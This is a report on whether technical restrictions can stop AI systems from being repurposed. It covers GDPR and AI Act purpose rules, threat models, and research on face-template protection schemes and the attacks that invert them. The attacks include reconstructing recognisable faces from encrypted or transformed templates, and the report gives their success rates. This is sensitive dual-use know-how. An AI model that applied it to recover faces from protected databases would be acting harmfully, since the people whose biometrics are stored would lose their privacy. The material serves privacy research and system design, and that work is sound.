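# Can technical restrictions stop a deployed AI system from being repurposed?

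## What does it mean to limit a system's purpose by technical means?

Purpose limitation is the rule that data or a system may serve only stated purposes and compatible ones. Singapore's Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, TraceTogether, illustrates the problem the rule addresses. According to SiliconANGLE's *Singapore’s COVID-19 contact tracing app can be used in criminal investigations* (2021), almost 80% of the population was using the app, and its website said the data would be used only for contact tracing. But in January 2021, Minister of State Tan confirmed in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations.

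This is usually called function creep, the gradual or sudden use of a system for purposes it was not introduced for. Singapore's case was sudden. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a slower kind in which nobody breaks into the system. In its hypothetical case, a retailer buys an AI tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. After a while, the personnel department feeds the tool performance reviews and attendance records and has it assess existing staff for promotion. In milder variants, the department only extends the tool to every job it advertises, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page that the vendor supplied.

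Laws and contracts forbid some repurposing. A technical restriction is meant to enforce the limit through the system's design, cryptography or hardware, so that the unwanted use fails or becomes expensive even for someone willing to ignore those rules.

### Purpose limitation in data protection law

The best-known legal version of purpose limitation is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 5(1)(b), organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. An organisation must therefore set the purpose by the time it collects the data.

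A later use only has to be compatible with the original one, and the regulation treats archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics as compatible in advance. For most other uses, the organisation assesses compatibility itself. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a preprint of January 2024, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier find the criteria for this assessment rather thin and arbitrary. They also point out that an organisation can skip the assessment if the person consents, and that many people are in no position to refuse.

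In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) disagree with scholars and politicians who have wanted to drop purpose limitation on the ground that the value of large datasets lies in uses nobody foresaw. They review the computational evidence on profiling and personalisation and conclude that such systems could work with much less data than they now use. In their view, the real obstacles are that legal standards are hard to turn into measurements, engineers lack concrete guidance, using less data can make a system less fair to some groups, and regulators enforce the law too little. Another obstacle, especially relevant here, is that developers have no practical way to remove personal data from a trained model without considerable cost.

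### Why the rule loses hold of a trained model

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples it receives. The developer can then delete the examples, and the model still works.

Many models use their weights to turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar inputs, such as two photographs of the same face, produce similar lists. A face recognition system stores an embedding for each enrolled person, called a face template, and compares new photographs with it. A template stored under someone's name is a record about that person, who can ask what it is for. The weights that produced it contain traces of perhaps millions of people but are not stored under any person's name.

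Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier follow the data through three steps to show where the GDPR's purpose limitation stops applying. First, a developer trains a model on personal data, and the GDPR applies. Training produces a set of weights, which lawyers do not commonly regard as personal data. If the developer used good anonymisation techniques in training, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier treat the weights as anonymous and therefore outside the regulation. When someone then applies the model to a person, the output may be personal data again, but its use is no longer limited to the purpose for which the training data were collected. That person is usually not among those whose data trained the model. A model trained on people X₁ to Xₙ can yield a guess about a person T who never gave anyone any data.

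Their argument does not depend on whether weights are personal data. Even if a court held that some are, the harm at issue would still fall largely on T, but the GDPR's purpose rule exists to protect X₁ to Xₙ.

### A purpose limit for models

The main example is a university hospital that trains a model to recognise depression or anxiety disorders from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteered for research that might improve psychiatric care. An insurer could later buy the model and run it on calls to its telephone hotline, or it could obtain the anonymised recordings and medical records and train its own model. The insurer would need a legal basis for scoring an applicant, but an applicant who refuses consent may get no policy. There is a partial precedent for insurers obtaining the data, because UK Biobank, a British store of health data for research, shared anonymised datasets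 with insurance providers.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. Under purpose limitation for models, anyone may train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. Under purpose limitation for training datasets, anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove the dataset's original purposes, even if the data have changed hands or been anonymised. Both the training and the later use of the model must keep to those purposes.

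Before training, developers would also have to assess which harmful second uses their model might permit, including unintended ones. If they found high-risk uses, they would have to register the model with a public authority and wait for its decision before publishing the weights. The authority could instead require hosted access, where the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and answers requests from approved parties. Hosted access is the only part of the scheme that restricts use technically, since the other parts depend on a supervisor finding out about violations.

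The proposal suits the hospital's model better than a general-purpose language model, whose training text comes from many writers with different purposes. It also remains a proposal. In a June 2025 talk under the same title, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) said that neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act covers the reuse of trained models and anonymised training data.

### What the AI Act attaches to a change of purpose

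The AI Act attaches certain consequences to a change of purpose. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education or law enforcement. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider (the company that develops the system) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

Suppose an operator, the organisation that runs the deployed system, uses a general chat system to build a tool that filters job applicants. Under *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk), an operator that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk legally becomes the provider of the new system and takes on a provider's duties. Giving a new purpose to a system that was already high-risk can count as a "substantial modification", which CERRE explains requires a new conformity assessment, the check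 that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act prohibits a short list of practices outright. For any other purpose, whoever repurposes a system may go ahead after taking on the responsibility and paperwork.

The original provider cannot block the change through the Act either. It ceases to be the provider of that system and must help the new provider with documentation and technical access. If it had clearly specified that the system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, it does not have to help, but the new use can still proceed. The European Commission takes the view in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that terms of service are not enough to exclude high-risk uses that the provider's marketing or examples promote.

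The boundary is hard to draw in everyday use. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant, which some HR staff then use to compare candidates. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, and a strict answer would affect a great many offices. According to the European Commission, the high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

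### Rule, promise and restriction

A legal rule binds everyone within its reach, including people who never agreed to it, but it is mostly enforced after someone breaks it, and legislators can rewrite it. An annex to UK data protection law now lists purposes that organisations may treat as compatible with the original one, subject to conditions set out in the ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*. In October 2026, EU member states agreed on a position for reforming the GDPR. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it would let developers rely expressly on their "legitimate interest" to process personal data without consent when they build or run AI. The same governments rejected a European Commission plan to narrow the definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament expects to settle its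 own position in February 2027, so the EU reform is not yet law.

A contractual promise binds only those who made it, and only while they exist and someone with standing is willing to sue. A conflicting statute overrides it.

TraceTogether combined a promise with technical restrictions. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021), the responsible minister, told parliament that each phone or token stored its contact records locally in encrypted form and deleted them after 25 days. Local storage did not prevent police access, because officers could order a person to hand over the device. Deletion was a stronger restriction, since officers could not read records that a seized phone no longer held.

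Technical restrictions have their own weakness, because they cannot check the purpose of a use directly. In the hospital example, the voice model does the same arithmetic on a patient's recording as on an insurance applicant's. The purpose depends on who is asking and why, and a processor has no access to either. Engineers therefore have to check something else, such as possession of a key (the secret values on which an encryption depends), the identity of the running program, the type of input or the number of requests. A restriction based on these checks will sometimes block a use that a lawyer would call compatible, and will sometimes allow a forbidden use that passes the same checks as a permitted one.

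### Four adversaries

How well a restriction works depends on who is trying to get around it. Security engineers describe this attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, have and be able to do. Four kinds of attacker matter for repurposing.

An outside thief steals a copy of something, such as a template database or a file of weights, but does not get a key that the operator keeps elsewhere. The thief can, however, work on the copy for years on private machines, where nobody counts the attempts.

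Ordinary users can access the system only through an account, where they choose the inputs and see the outputs. They may repurpose it without hostile intent, like the personnel staff who gradually start using the office AI assistant to compare candidates. A provider or operator can monitor users, limit what they do and close their accounts.

The operator is much harder to restrict. It owns the machines and the data, often holds the keys, writes the settings and decides whether anyone keeps a log. Much of computer security exists to protect the operator from the other two parties, but purpose limitation requires a system that resists its own administrator. The retailer that used its hiring tool on its own staff did not need to attack the system. A separate provider that still runs the model can act as a check on the operator, but there is no such check when one company fills both roles.

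The last party to consider is whoever later takes control of the system, whether through a sale, a seizure, a legal order, a new government or a new policy. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier warn that a harmful second use can come years later, from companies that emerged from a merger or acquisition of the original firm. Such a successor inherits the machines, the keys and often the staff who know how everything works, but it may not share the intentions of the people who built the system. However, it cannot inherit data that its predecessor never collected or a key that its predecessor destroyed.

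### Four questions for any restriction

Designs differ a good deal, from transformed face templates to locked processors, but the same four questions can be put to all of them.

1. What secret or hardware does the restriction rest on, and who holds it? Encryption with a key in the operator's own safe may defeat the thief and does nothing against the operator. If a third party holds the key, the question moves to that party, and to whoever can give it orders.

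2. Does the permitted use itself reveal what the restriction hides? A protected face template still has to answer whether a new photograph matches, and a hosted model still has to return useful outputs. Every answer carries some information. An adversary who may ask often enough might assemble the hidden thing from permitted answers, with the lock intact.

3. Can the operator change the configuration? Many limits are settings: a threshold, a filter, a list of approved users, a retention period. If the operator can alter the setting, or install an update that does, then the restriction lasts as long as the operator's present policy.

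4. What would it cost to replace the restricted thing with an unrestricted one? A lock on one model matters less when a similar one is free to download, or when fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, can produce a substitute cheaply. The insurer in the hospital example faces this choice. If the voice model is locked but the anonymised recordings are for sale, the lock costs the insurer the price of the recordings and of training its own model.

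## How were face templates meant to be made irreversible and unlinkable?

For more than two decades, engineers have tried to store faces in a form that works for one recognition system and is of little use for anything else. This field is called biometric template protection. A protected template is a face template that has been transformed or encrypted, and it should allow matching without revealing the original. The field's goals are precise enough for other researchers to test whether a method meets them.

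### From photograph to match

When a person enrols, a neural network converts a picture of them into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (now often 512), and the system stores it as the face template. When the person returns, the network computes a second embedding from a new picture, and the system measures the distance between the two lists. The usual measure is cosine distance, which treats each list as an arrow and compares only the arrows' directions.

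Two pictures of one person never produce identical numbers, because lighting, pose and expression change. The system therefore accepts any pair whose distance is below a threshold. A common setting gives a false match rate of 0.1%, so the system wrongly accepts one in a thousand comparisons between different people. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but rejects more genuine users. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) found in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* that, at the 0.1% setting, one network wrongly rejected 0.1% of genuine pairs of studio photographs and 1.4% of genuine pairs from a camera inside a car.

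A phone that unlocks for its owner performs verification, which compares the new embedding only with the template of the person the user claims to be. In identification, the system compares the new embedding with every template in the database and returns the closest one.

An unprotected template can be used well beyond the gate or phone that created it. *Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios* (Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, 2021) notes that researchers have reconstructed approximate pictures of faces from embeddings and extracted traits such as sex, race and age. Someone with two databases made by the same network can also compare them to find people who appear in both. If a template is stolen, its owner would find it very hard to replace their face as they would a password.

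### What the standards require

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the international standard numbered 24745, sets the requirements. Under its strict definition of irreversibility, knowledge of the protected template "cannot be used to determine any information" about the original biometric data. Unlinkability means that nobody can link two protected templates to each other or to the person they came from. Renewability means that the operator can derive many unlinkable templates from one face, and so can cancel a leaked template and issue a new one. In the talk *ISO/IEC 30136 Performance Testing of Template Protection Schemes*, Gomez-Barrero (2025) added the practical condition that protection must preserve accuracy, template size and speed.

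The definition of irreversibility, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with matching, which always reveals something about the face. The companion standard on testing, ISO/IEC 30136, *Information technology* (2018), describes the field in looser terms, under which a protected template may reveal partial information but not enough to reconstruct the person's biometric characteristics.

Unlinkability comes closest to purpose limitation. A note in ISO/IEC 24745 states that the protected identifier "has no meaning outside the service domain". If a method achieves this, a bank's face database is useless to an employer. But unlinkability only limits where a template works. Within the bank's own system, the template works as well for a police request as for a withdrawal.

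Under the same standard, a template under ordinary encryption does not count as a protected identifier if the system can decrypt it before comparison. Such a system exposes the original template every time it checks someone, and it must keep the decryption key accessible to do so.

How well a method protects templates also depends on what the attacker has. ISO/IEC 30136 sets out several threat models, which Gomez-Barrero summarises. A naive attacker has some protected templates and can use the system only as a black box. A collision attacker also has a large collection of biometric data and a protection system similar to the target. The general models assume the attacker fully knows the system and the statistics of the enrolled data. The key stays secret in the mildest of these models, but the attacker has it too in the harshest, called full disclosure.

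The standard describes its adversary as someone who compromises an enrolment database, in other words a thief. Full disclosure assumes that the adversary has the templates and the keys and knows how the whole system works. This describes many operators, and anyone who takes over from them, so it is the most important test for repurposing, even though it seems extreme for a thief, who would have to steal or learn all of this.

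### Where each method keeps its secret

Websites protect passwords with a cryptographic hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. This does not work directly on embeddings, because the slightest change in the input produces a completely different hash, and embeddings of the same face differ from picture to picture. Methods for protecting face embeddings therefore have to tolerate small differences.

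Keyed transformations use a key to scramble an embedding while keeping similar embeddings similar. BioHashing multiplies the embedding by a user-specific random matrix, then turns each resulting number into a 1 if it exceeds a cut-off and a 0 otherwise. To compare two protected templates, the system counts the positions where they differ. Index-of-Max hashing also uses random projections, or random reorderings, but records only the position of the largest number in each result. *MLP-Hash* (Otroshi Shahreza, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, 2022) uses the key to seed a random number generator that sets the weights of a small neural network. The embedding passes through this untrained network, and each output becomes a 1 if it is above the average and a 0 otherwise.

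The secret in these methods is the user's key. The user can carry it on a card or a phone, or the operator can store it, preferably away from the templates. An operator that has all the keys can apply them one after another to any photograph, and so search a database that was only meant for verification.

The keys also contribute to recognition accuracy. On a standard set of photographs, one of the networks that Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested accepted 93.3% of genuine pairs without protection and 99.4% with MLP-Hash, at a false match rate of 0.1%. Protection raised the acceptance rate because different keys make the templates of similar-looking people less alike. When every impostor had the victim's key, keeping false matches at 0.1% required a threshold that accepted only 47.4% of genuine pairs. With ArcFace, a stronger network, the rate fell only from 98.9% to 95.5%.

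Biometric cryptosystems tie a face to a random secret. The best known is fuzzy commitment, which Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021), in *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems*, explain in a survey of the field. At enrolment, the system picks a random codeword, subtracts it from the template and stores the difference together with a hash of the codeword:

stored difference = template − codeword

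When the person returns, the system subtracts the stored difference from the new template. The result is the codeword plus any change between the old and new templates. If the change is small, an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair garbled transmissions, restores the exact codeword, and the codeword's hash matches the stored one.

In a fuzzy vault, the random secret supplies the coefficients of a polynomial. The system evaluates the polynomial at the values in the template and hides the resulting points among many fake ones. Someone with a similar enough template can pick out the real points and recover the polynomial. The system again checks the result against a stored hash.

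Neither method requires the operator to store a key, because a matching face acts as the key and is needed to recover the codeword or polynomial. This is an advantage over keeping a list of user keys, but faces are hard to keep secret. An operator that already has good photographs of its customers, or can take them at the door, can use those photographs to open the customers' records.

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the template can stay encrypted even during comparison. If a computer adds two encrypted numbers, decrypting the result with the key gives the sum of the originals. In principle this doesn't reduce accuracy, because the encrypted calculation gives the same score as the ordinary one. The method has traditionally been slow, and Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) set out in *IDFace* to speed it up for large databases.

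IDFace uses two servers. The local server stores the encrypted face templates and a public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt. The key server has only the secret key and never receives the templates. When a new face arrives, the local server calculates an encrypted similarity score for every enrolled person and sends the scores to the key server, which decrypts them and finds the highest. If that score passes the threshold, the key server reports which entry it belongs to.

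To speed this up, Kim and colleagues simplify the templates before encryption. The numbers with the largest absolute values become 1 or −1, according to their sign, and the rest become 0. Comparing such lists takes only additions and subtractions, which are much faster than multiplication on encrypted data. IDFace searched a million encrypted templates in 126 milliseconds, about twice as long as an unencrypted search, and more accurate settings took up to 753 milliseconds. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the usual benchmarks. Computing time is no longer a strong reason to reject encrypted matching at this scale.

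The protection now depends entirely on keeping the two servers separate. A thief who copies the local server's database cannot read it. But homomorphic encryption gives no protection under full disclosure, so a company that runs both servers, or a government that can give orders to both, can decrypt the whole database. The local server also receives each new template unencrypted, so encryption does not hide the people who walk up to the camera. It also does not limit whom the operator searches for, because the key server answers a query about a wanted person like any other.

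Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues rejected it for a project on distributing humanitarian aid. They objected to the computing load and argued that nobody can guarantee the safe storage of a decryption key in such a volatile setting.

Other methods alter the photograph before a recognition network processes it, for instance by scrambling blocks of the image or warping it. Some use a user's key to determine the distortion. Without a key, there is no secret, so protection depends on how much information the transformation destroys. A keyless transformation also alters a face the same way in every database, so anyone can match records between databases that use it, and a person whose record leaks cannot get a different one. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel identify the same weakness in a network trained to produce one fixed code for each face, because the code cannot be renewed. Image warping has a poor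 record even with keys. The survey describes a study that advised against it because recognition networks handled some warps like ordinary variation in a face and effectively ignored them.

### PolyProtect, step by step

Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel designed PolyProtect, a keyed transformation, so that a protected template would be irreversible even for someone who knows every parameter. If this works, it stops the operator as well as a thief from reversing the template, which homomorphic encryption cannot do once one party controls both servers.

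The method takes five numbers from the embedding, v₁ to v₅, and combines them into one:

p₁ = c₁·v₁^e₁ + c₂·v₂^e₂ + c₃·v₃^e₃ + c₄·v₄^e₄ + c₅·v₅^e₅

The coefficients c₁ to c₅ are different nonzero whole numbers between −50 and 50. The exponents e₁ to e₅ are the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. The coefficients and exponents together form the key, which is normally different for each user.

Suppose the first five values of an embedding are 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.1, the coefficients are 12, −7, 30, 45 and −21, and the exponents are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The five terms are then 0.12, 1.4, 0.81, 0.000014 and −0.0021, and their sum, about 2.328, is the first number of the protected template. The fourth value adds almost nothing to the sum because the fifth power of a small number is tiny, so Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel did not use exponents above 5.

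The same formula and key then turn the next five values into p₂, and so on to the end of the list. Since 512 is not a multiple of five, three zeros fill up the last group, and the 512 values become 103. The system stores these as the protected template at enrolment. At verification, it applies the user's key to the new embedding and compares the result with the stored template by cosine distance. The operator should store the keys separately or leave them with the users.

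### Why an equation count looked like proof

An attacker who has the protected template and the key knows everything in the formula except the embedding values, which leaves 103 equations with 512 unknowns. A system with fewer equations than unknowns generally has no unique solution, just as x + y = 10 does not determine x and y. Here 409 of the unknowns are free to vary, so infinitely many embeddings would produce the same protected template.

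Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel added a second argument, based on the Abel–Ruffini theorem. Under this theorem, there is no general formula for solving polynomial equations of degree five or higher, as there is for quadratic equations. They concluded that PolyProtect templates are "theoretically irreversible". In 2026, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues still considered the equation argument mathematically sound.

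The argument is sound, but it shows only that nobody can work out the one true embedding from the equations alone. An attacker has other information too, and can succeed without recovering the true embedding.

First, only some solutions are plausible faces. Embedding values have a limited range and precision, and some values are much more common than others. A full-disclosure attacker knows how these values are typically distributed. As a simple example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, but if the attacker knows that both numbers lie between 4.9 and 5.1, every remaining solution is close to (5, 5).

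Second, a recognition system accepts any embedding within its threshold, which has to be loose enough to admit the same person in different light. An approximate embedding within that threshold can be used to impersonate the person in a system that stores unprotected templates. The Abel–Ruffini theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns exact formulas, and computers routinely find approximate solutions to equations that have no such formula.

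Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel made both points themselves in 2021, so they also tested PolyProtect experimentally and found that templates were easy to invert under some settings. Such testing was unusual at the time. In a survey the same year, they found that most claims of irreversibility rested on theoretical assumptions or estimates, with little testing on real face recognition systems.

### More overlap, more accuracy, more information

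Another important setting in PolyProtect is how much the groups of five overlap. With an overlap of 4, the first group contains values 1 to 5, the second contains values 2 to 6, and most values enter five equations instead of one. More overlap also makes the protected template longer.

The table gives the figures that Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues report for 512-value embeddings. The last column shows the share of genuine pairs that the system wrongly rejected at a false match rate of 0.1%, using the EdgeFace network on pictures taken inside a car. Without protection, the system wrongly rejected 2.0% of genuine pairs.

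| Overlap | Numbers in the protected template | Unknowns minus equations | Genuine pairs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 409 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 128 | 384 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 170 | 342 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 255 | 257 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 508 | 4 | 1.0% |

Accuracy improves with overlap because the longer template retains more of the original embedding. The 2021 experiments used 128-value embeddings and phone and laptop recordings of 152 people, and the effect was larger at stricter settings. At a false match rate of 0.01%, one system recognised 98.9% of genuine pairs without protection, 89.4% with protection but no overlap, and 99.6% with protection and an overlap of 4. As with MLP-Hash, the improvement over unprotected matching probably comes from each person having their own key. When Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel let impostors use their victims' keys, protected matching was generally less accurate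 than unprotected matching.

Accuracy also depends on how the operator scales the embeddings. EdgeFace produces values between about −0.7 and 0.7, while another network, iResNet100, produces values between about −4 and 4. Raising these larger values to the fifth power greatly exaggerated the differences between two pictures of the same person. Without overlap, the protected system wrongly rejected 53.3% of genuine pairs of studio photographs. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues reduced this to 0.3% by first scaling all embeddings to a common range.

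The overlap also shows why counting equations is a weak measure of safety. A template with an overlap of 4 contains nearly all the information in the embedding, but it still has fewer equations than unknowns (508 against 512), so by this measure it is just as irreversible as a template with 409 more unknowns than equations. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel advised against an overlap of 4 from the start and recommended 2 as the best general compromise between accuracy and irreversibility.

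### One key for everyone

PolyProtect relies on individual keys to make templates unlinkable. Two templates of one person, made with different keys, should look like templates of two different people. This caused a difficulty for the aid project, because a person who enrols five times under five keys appears in the database as five people, and an aid organisation may want to know whether someone has enrolled twice to collect more than their share.

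Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, therefore examine using a single key for everyone in the system. With one key, the organisation can compare any two templates in its database directly and find duplicates. In their experiments, three ways of choosing this key kept the templates irreversible against the attack they tested.

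It also gives up unlinkability within that database. Templates in another organisation's system remain unlinkable only if that organisation uses a different key, and two organisations that agree to share a key can match their records. The same algorithm can therefore hide or reveal a person's second enrolment, depending on how the operator assigns the keys.

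## Can a protected face template be turned back into a face?

Researchers began with unprotected templates. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who has a stolen template but no photograph of the victim. The attacker can run the recognition network that produced the template, perhaps after buying the vendor's software, but does not know the network's inner workings. The researchers turned each template, a list of 128 numbers, into a small picture of a face and checked whether the recognition system would accept it.

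One of their tests used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of about 13,000 photographs from the web. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the system accepted 95.2% of the reconstructions when it compared them with the photograph used to make the stolen template, and 58.1% when it compared them with a different photograph of the same person. As far as Mai and colleagues knew, almost all vendors at the time stored templates without protection, and the exceptions relied on special hardware, such as a secure part of the iPhone X's processor.

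Reconstructions have since become much better. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, assume a similar attacker but use a ready-made image generator, and in less than three seconds they produce a face that looks like an ordinary portrait. They tested the portraits on four recognition networks other than the one that had produced the template. At a looser false match rate of 1%, these networks accepted on average 84% of the portraits made from one network's templates and 77% of those made from another's. Splitting a template between two servers only partly protects it, because half of the numbers were still enough to recover the general structure of a face.

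For purpose limitation, the tests that matter most check whether other networks recognise the reconstructed face. An operator has little reason to impersonate its own customers, but it can use a picture that other systems recognise to search for a customer in any collection of photographs, which makes the template useful outside the system that created it.

Protection methods are meant to prevent this, but they can fail for different reasons. The transformation may leave too much of the face in the protected template. An unauthorized person may obtain the keys. Even if the mathematics is sound and the keys are safe, the system's ordinary responses may reveal the template. The distinction matters because a better transformation does not help an operator that stores an encryption key next to the templates.

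### When the attacker has the keys

*Breaking Template Protection* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) tested full disclosure, in which the attacker has a protected template, the protection method and its keys. The attacker can also run the recognition network, and in some tests knows everything about it. The researchers trained neural networks on public portraits to produce a face from a protected template. They then bypassed the camera and submitted the faces directly to a system that used the same recognition network but stored its templates unprotected.

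The table gives their results for ArcFace, one of the stronger recognition networks, at a false match rate of 0.1%. The second column shows how often the network accepted genuine users when their templates were unprotected. The other columns show how often it accepted faces reconstructed from protected templates.

| Photographs | Genuine users | Homomorphic encryption | BioHashing | MLP-Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
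| MOBIO (phone and laptop recordings) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 78.6% |
| LFW (web photographs) | 96.4% | 95.9% | 92.7% | 77.5% |
| AgeDB (a collection for research on age) | 98.1% | 82.4% | 62.5% | 36.4% |

On the LFW dataset, a face reconstructed from an encrypted template passed face verification almost as often as the real person did. The attacker decrypted the template with the key, without having to break the encryption. The result was an ordinary template with slightly rounded numbers. IDFace, the two-server search system, rounds its templates much more coarsely, so a company that decrypted them might reconstruct faces less accurately.

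BioHashing and MLP-Hash did better because there is nothing to decrypt, so even an attacker with the key has only the ones and zeros that the transformation produced. The difference is clearest on AgeDB, where the attack succeeded less than half as often against MLP-Hash as against encryption. With another recognition network, HRNet, the success rate fell to 11.8%. That is still more than a hundred times the rate for a stranger, but it is far below the rates on LFW, and a single figure for "protected templates" would hide this variation.

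It is not obvious why AgeDB was so much harder for the attacker. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel observe that reconstruction usually works better where recognition is more accurate, which fits their comparison between networks. That pattern does not explain the AgeDB result, because ArcFace recognised genuine users more reliably on AgeDB than on LFW.

The attacker also has to train a new network for each set of keys. Homomorphic encryption often uses one key for the whole database, so one trained network is enough to reconstruct everyone's face. If each user has an individual key, the attacker has to train a new network for each person. This is a considerable obstacle for a thief who wants a million faces, but much less of one for an operator, or its successor, that wants to find one particular person.

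Key arrangements also affect Han and colleagues' results for protected templates. They trained their attack on templates they had themselves protected, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. Everyone had the same key under MLP-Hash, while each test person had an individual key under PolyProtect. They also tested SlerpFace, a newer method that rotates an embedding towards random noise. The table shows how often four recognition networks accepted the resulting portraits at a false match rate of 1%. For the control in the last column, Han and colleagues gave the image generator unprotected templates without first converting them to the format it requires, so the portraits bore little relation to the right person.

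| Recognition network | Unprotected | MLP-Hash | PolyProtect | SlerpFace | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace | 98.3% | 82.1% | 50.3% | 79.4% | 7.5% |
| ElasticFace | 90.7% | 54.7% | 7.1% | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| GhostFaceNet | 66.5% | 56.5% | 5.6% | 7.8% | 5.1% |
| ArcFace | 76.9% | 71.6% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 11.4% |

PolyProtect and SlerpFace performed fairly well against three of the four networks, where the portraits were only slightly more successful than the control. The portraits fooled MobileFace, a lightweight network, much more easily. MLP-Hash did badly on all four networks, but this does not show that it is the weaker algorithm. It used one key for everyone, so the attack could learn to undo that key, which was not possible with PolyProtect's individual keys.

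### When the transformation keeps too much

In May 2026, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues reported that PolyProtect, which is meant to resist inversion even by someone who has the key, was easier to invert than the first tests had suggested. Their attacker has the protected template, the algorithm and the key, and also knows how values are distributed in the set of embeddings under attack. The researchers do not expect a real attacker to know this much. The attack produces an approximate embedding, not a picture, and counts as successful if a system with unprotected templates would accept that embedding as the person's.

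In the original tests, the attacker looked for an embedding with the right direction and length. This was harder than necessary, because recognition systems usually compare only directions. When Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues looked for the direction alone, they succeeded for 68.5% to 100% of templates with random keys, depending on the recognition network, the photographs and the overlap. These figures are for a false match rate of 0.1% and overlaps of 0 to 3.

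Attacks succeeded between 68.5% and 96.3% of the time even on templates without overlap, where the unknowns most outnumber the equations. A stricter threshold, with a false match rate of 0.01%, reduced the success rate to between 10.5% and 81.7%.

The transformation failed here, at least with random keys, but the problem was largely fixable. Some keys protect much better than others, so Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues had the system attack each new template before storing it. If the attack succeeded, the system discarded the key and tried another. The table shows the effect for embeddings from the EdgeFace network and pictures taken inside a car, at a false match rate of 0.1%.

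| Overlap | Templates inverted, random keys | Templates inverted, selected keys | Genuine pairs wrongly rejected, random keys | Genuine pairs wrongly rejected, selected keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.5% |

Across all tests at this setting, the attack inverted at most 4.4% of templates with selected keys. Accuracy was lower, but the car pictures were a difficult case. With studio photographs and an overlap of 3, the system wrongly rejected only 1.5% of genuine pairs. Selecting keys made templates about equally hard to invert at all four overlaps, so Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues now recommend an overlap of 3, the most accurate. With an overlap of 4, they could not find a suitable key for everyone.

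Finding a good key is slow. With EdgeFace and an overlap of 3, the system discarded an average of 477 keys per person and took about 25 minutes. A more lenient test cut this to 12 minutes, which is still too long for someone waiting at a desk. In their October follow-up, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues avoided the wait by choosing keys in advance, using random numbers in place of faces. The keys worked just as well on real embeddings.

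In the good keys, the coefficient of the first power was always small and the coefficient of the square was always large. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues suggest that a strong first-power term makes a template easier to invert. Squaring also hides whether the original number was positive or negative, which probably makes inversion harder.

In the follow-up, this choice also made a large difference when one key served a whole database, as proposed for the aid project. The attack inverted between 91.3% and 100% of templates when the shared key was random, but at most 3.4% when the key had passed the selection test for another person. When Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues assembled new keys from parts of good ones without testing the result, the attack inverted up to 10.1%.

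A selected key only has to survive the attack used to select it. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues define their worst-case attacker as the most powerful one discovered so far. The first PolyProtect tests also used a fully informed attacker, but a different measure of distance was enough to overturn their results. Selected keys are an improvement, but nobody has proved that they will resist new attacks.

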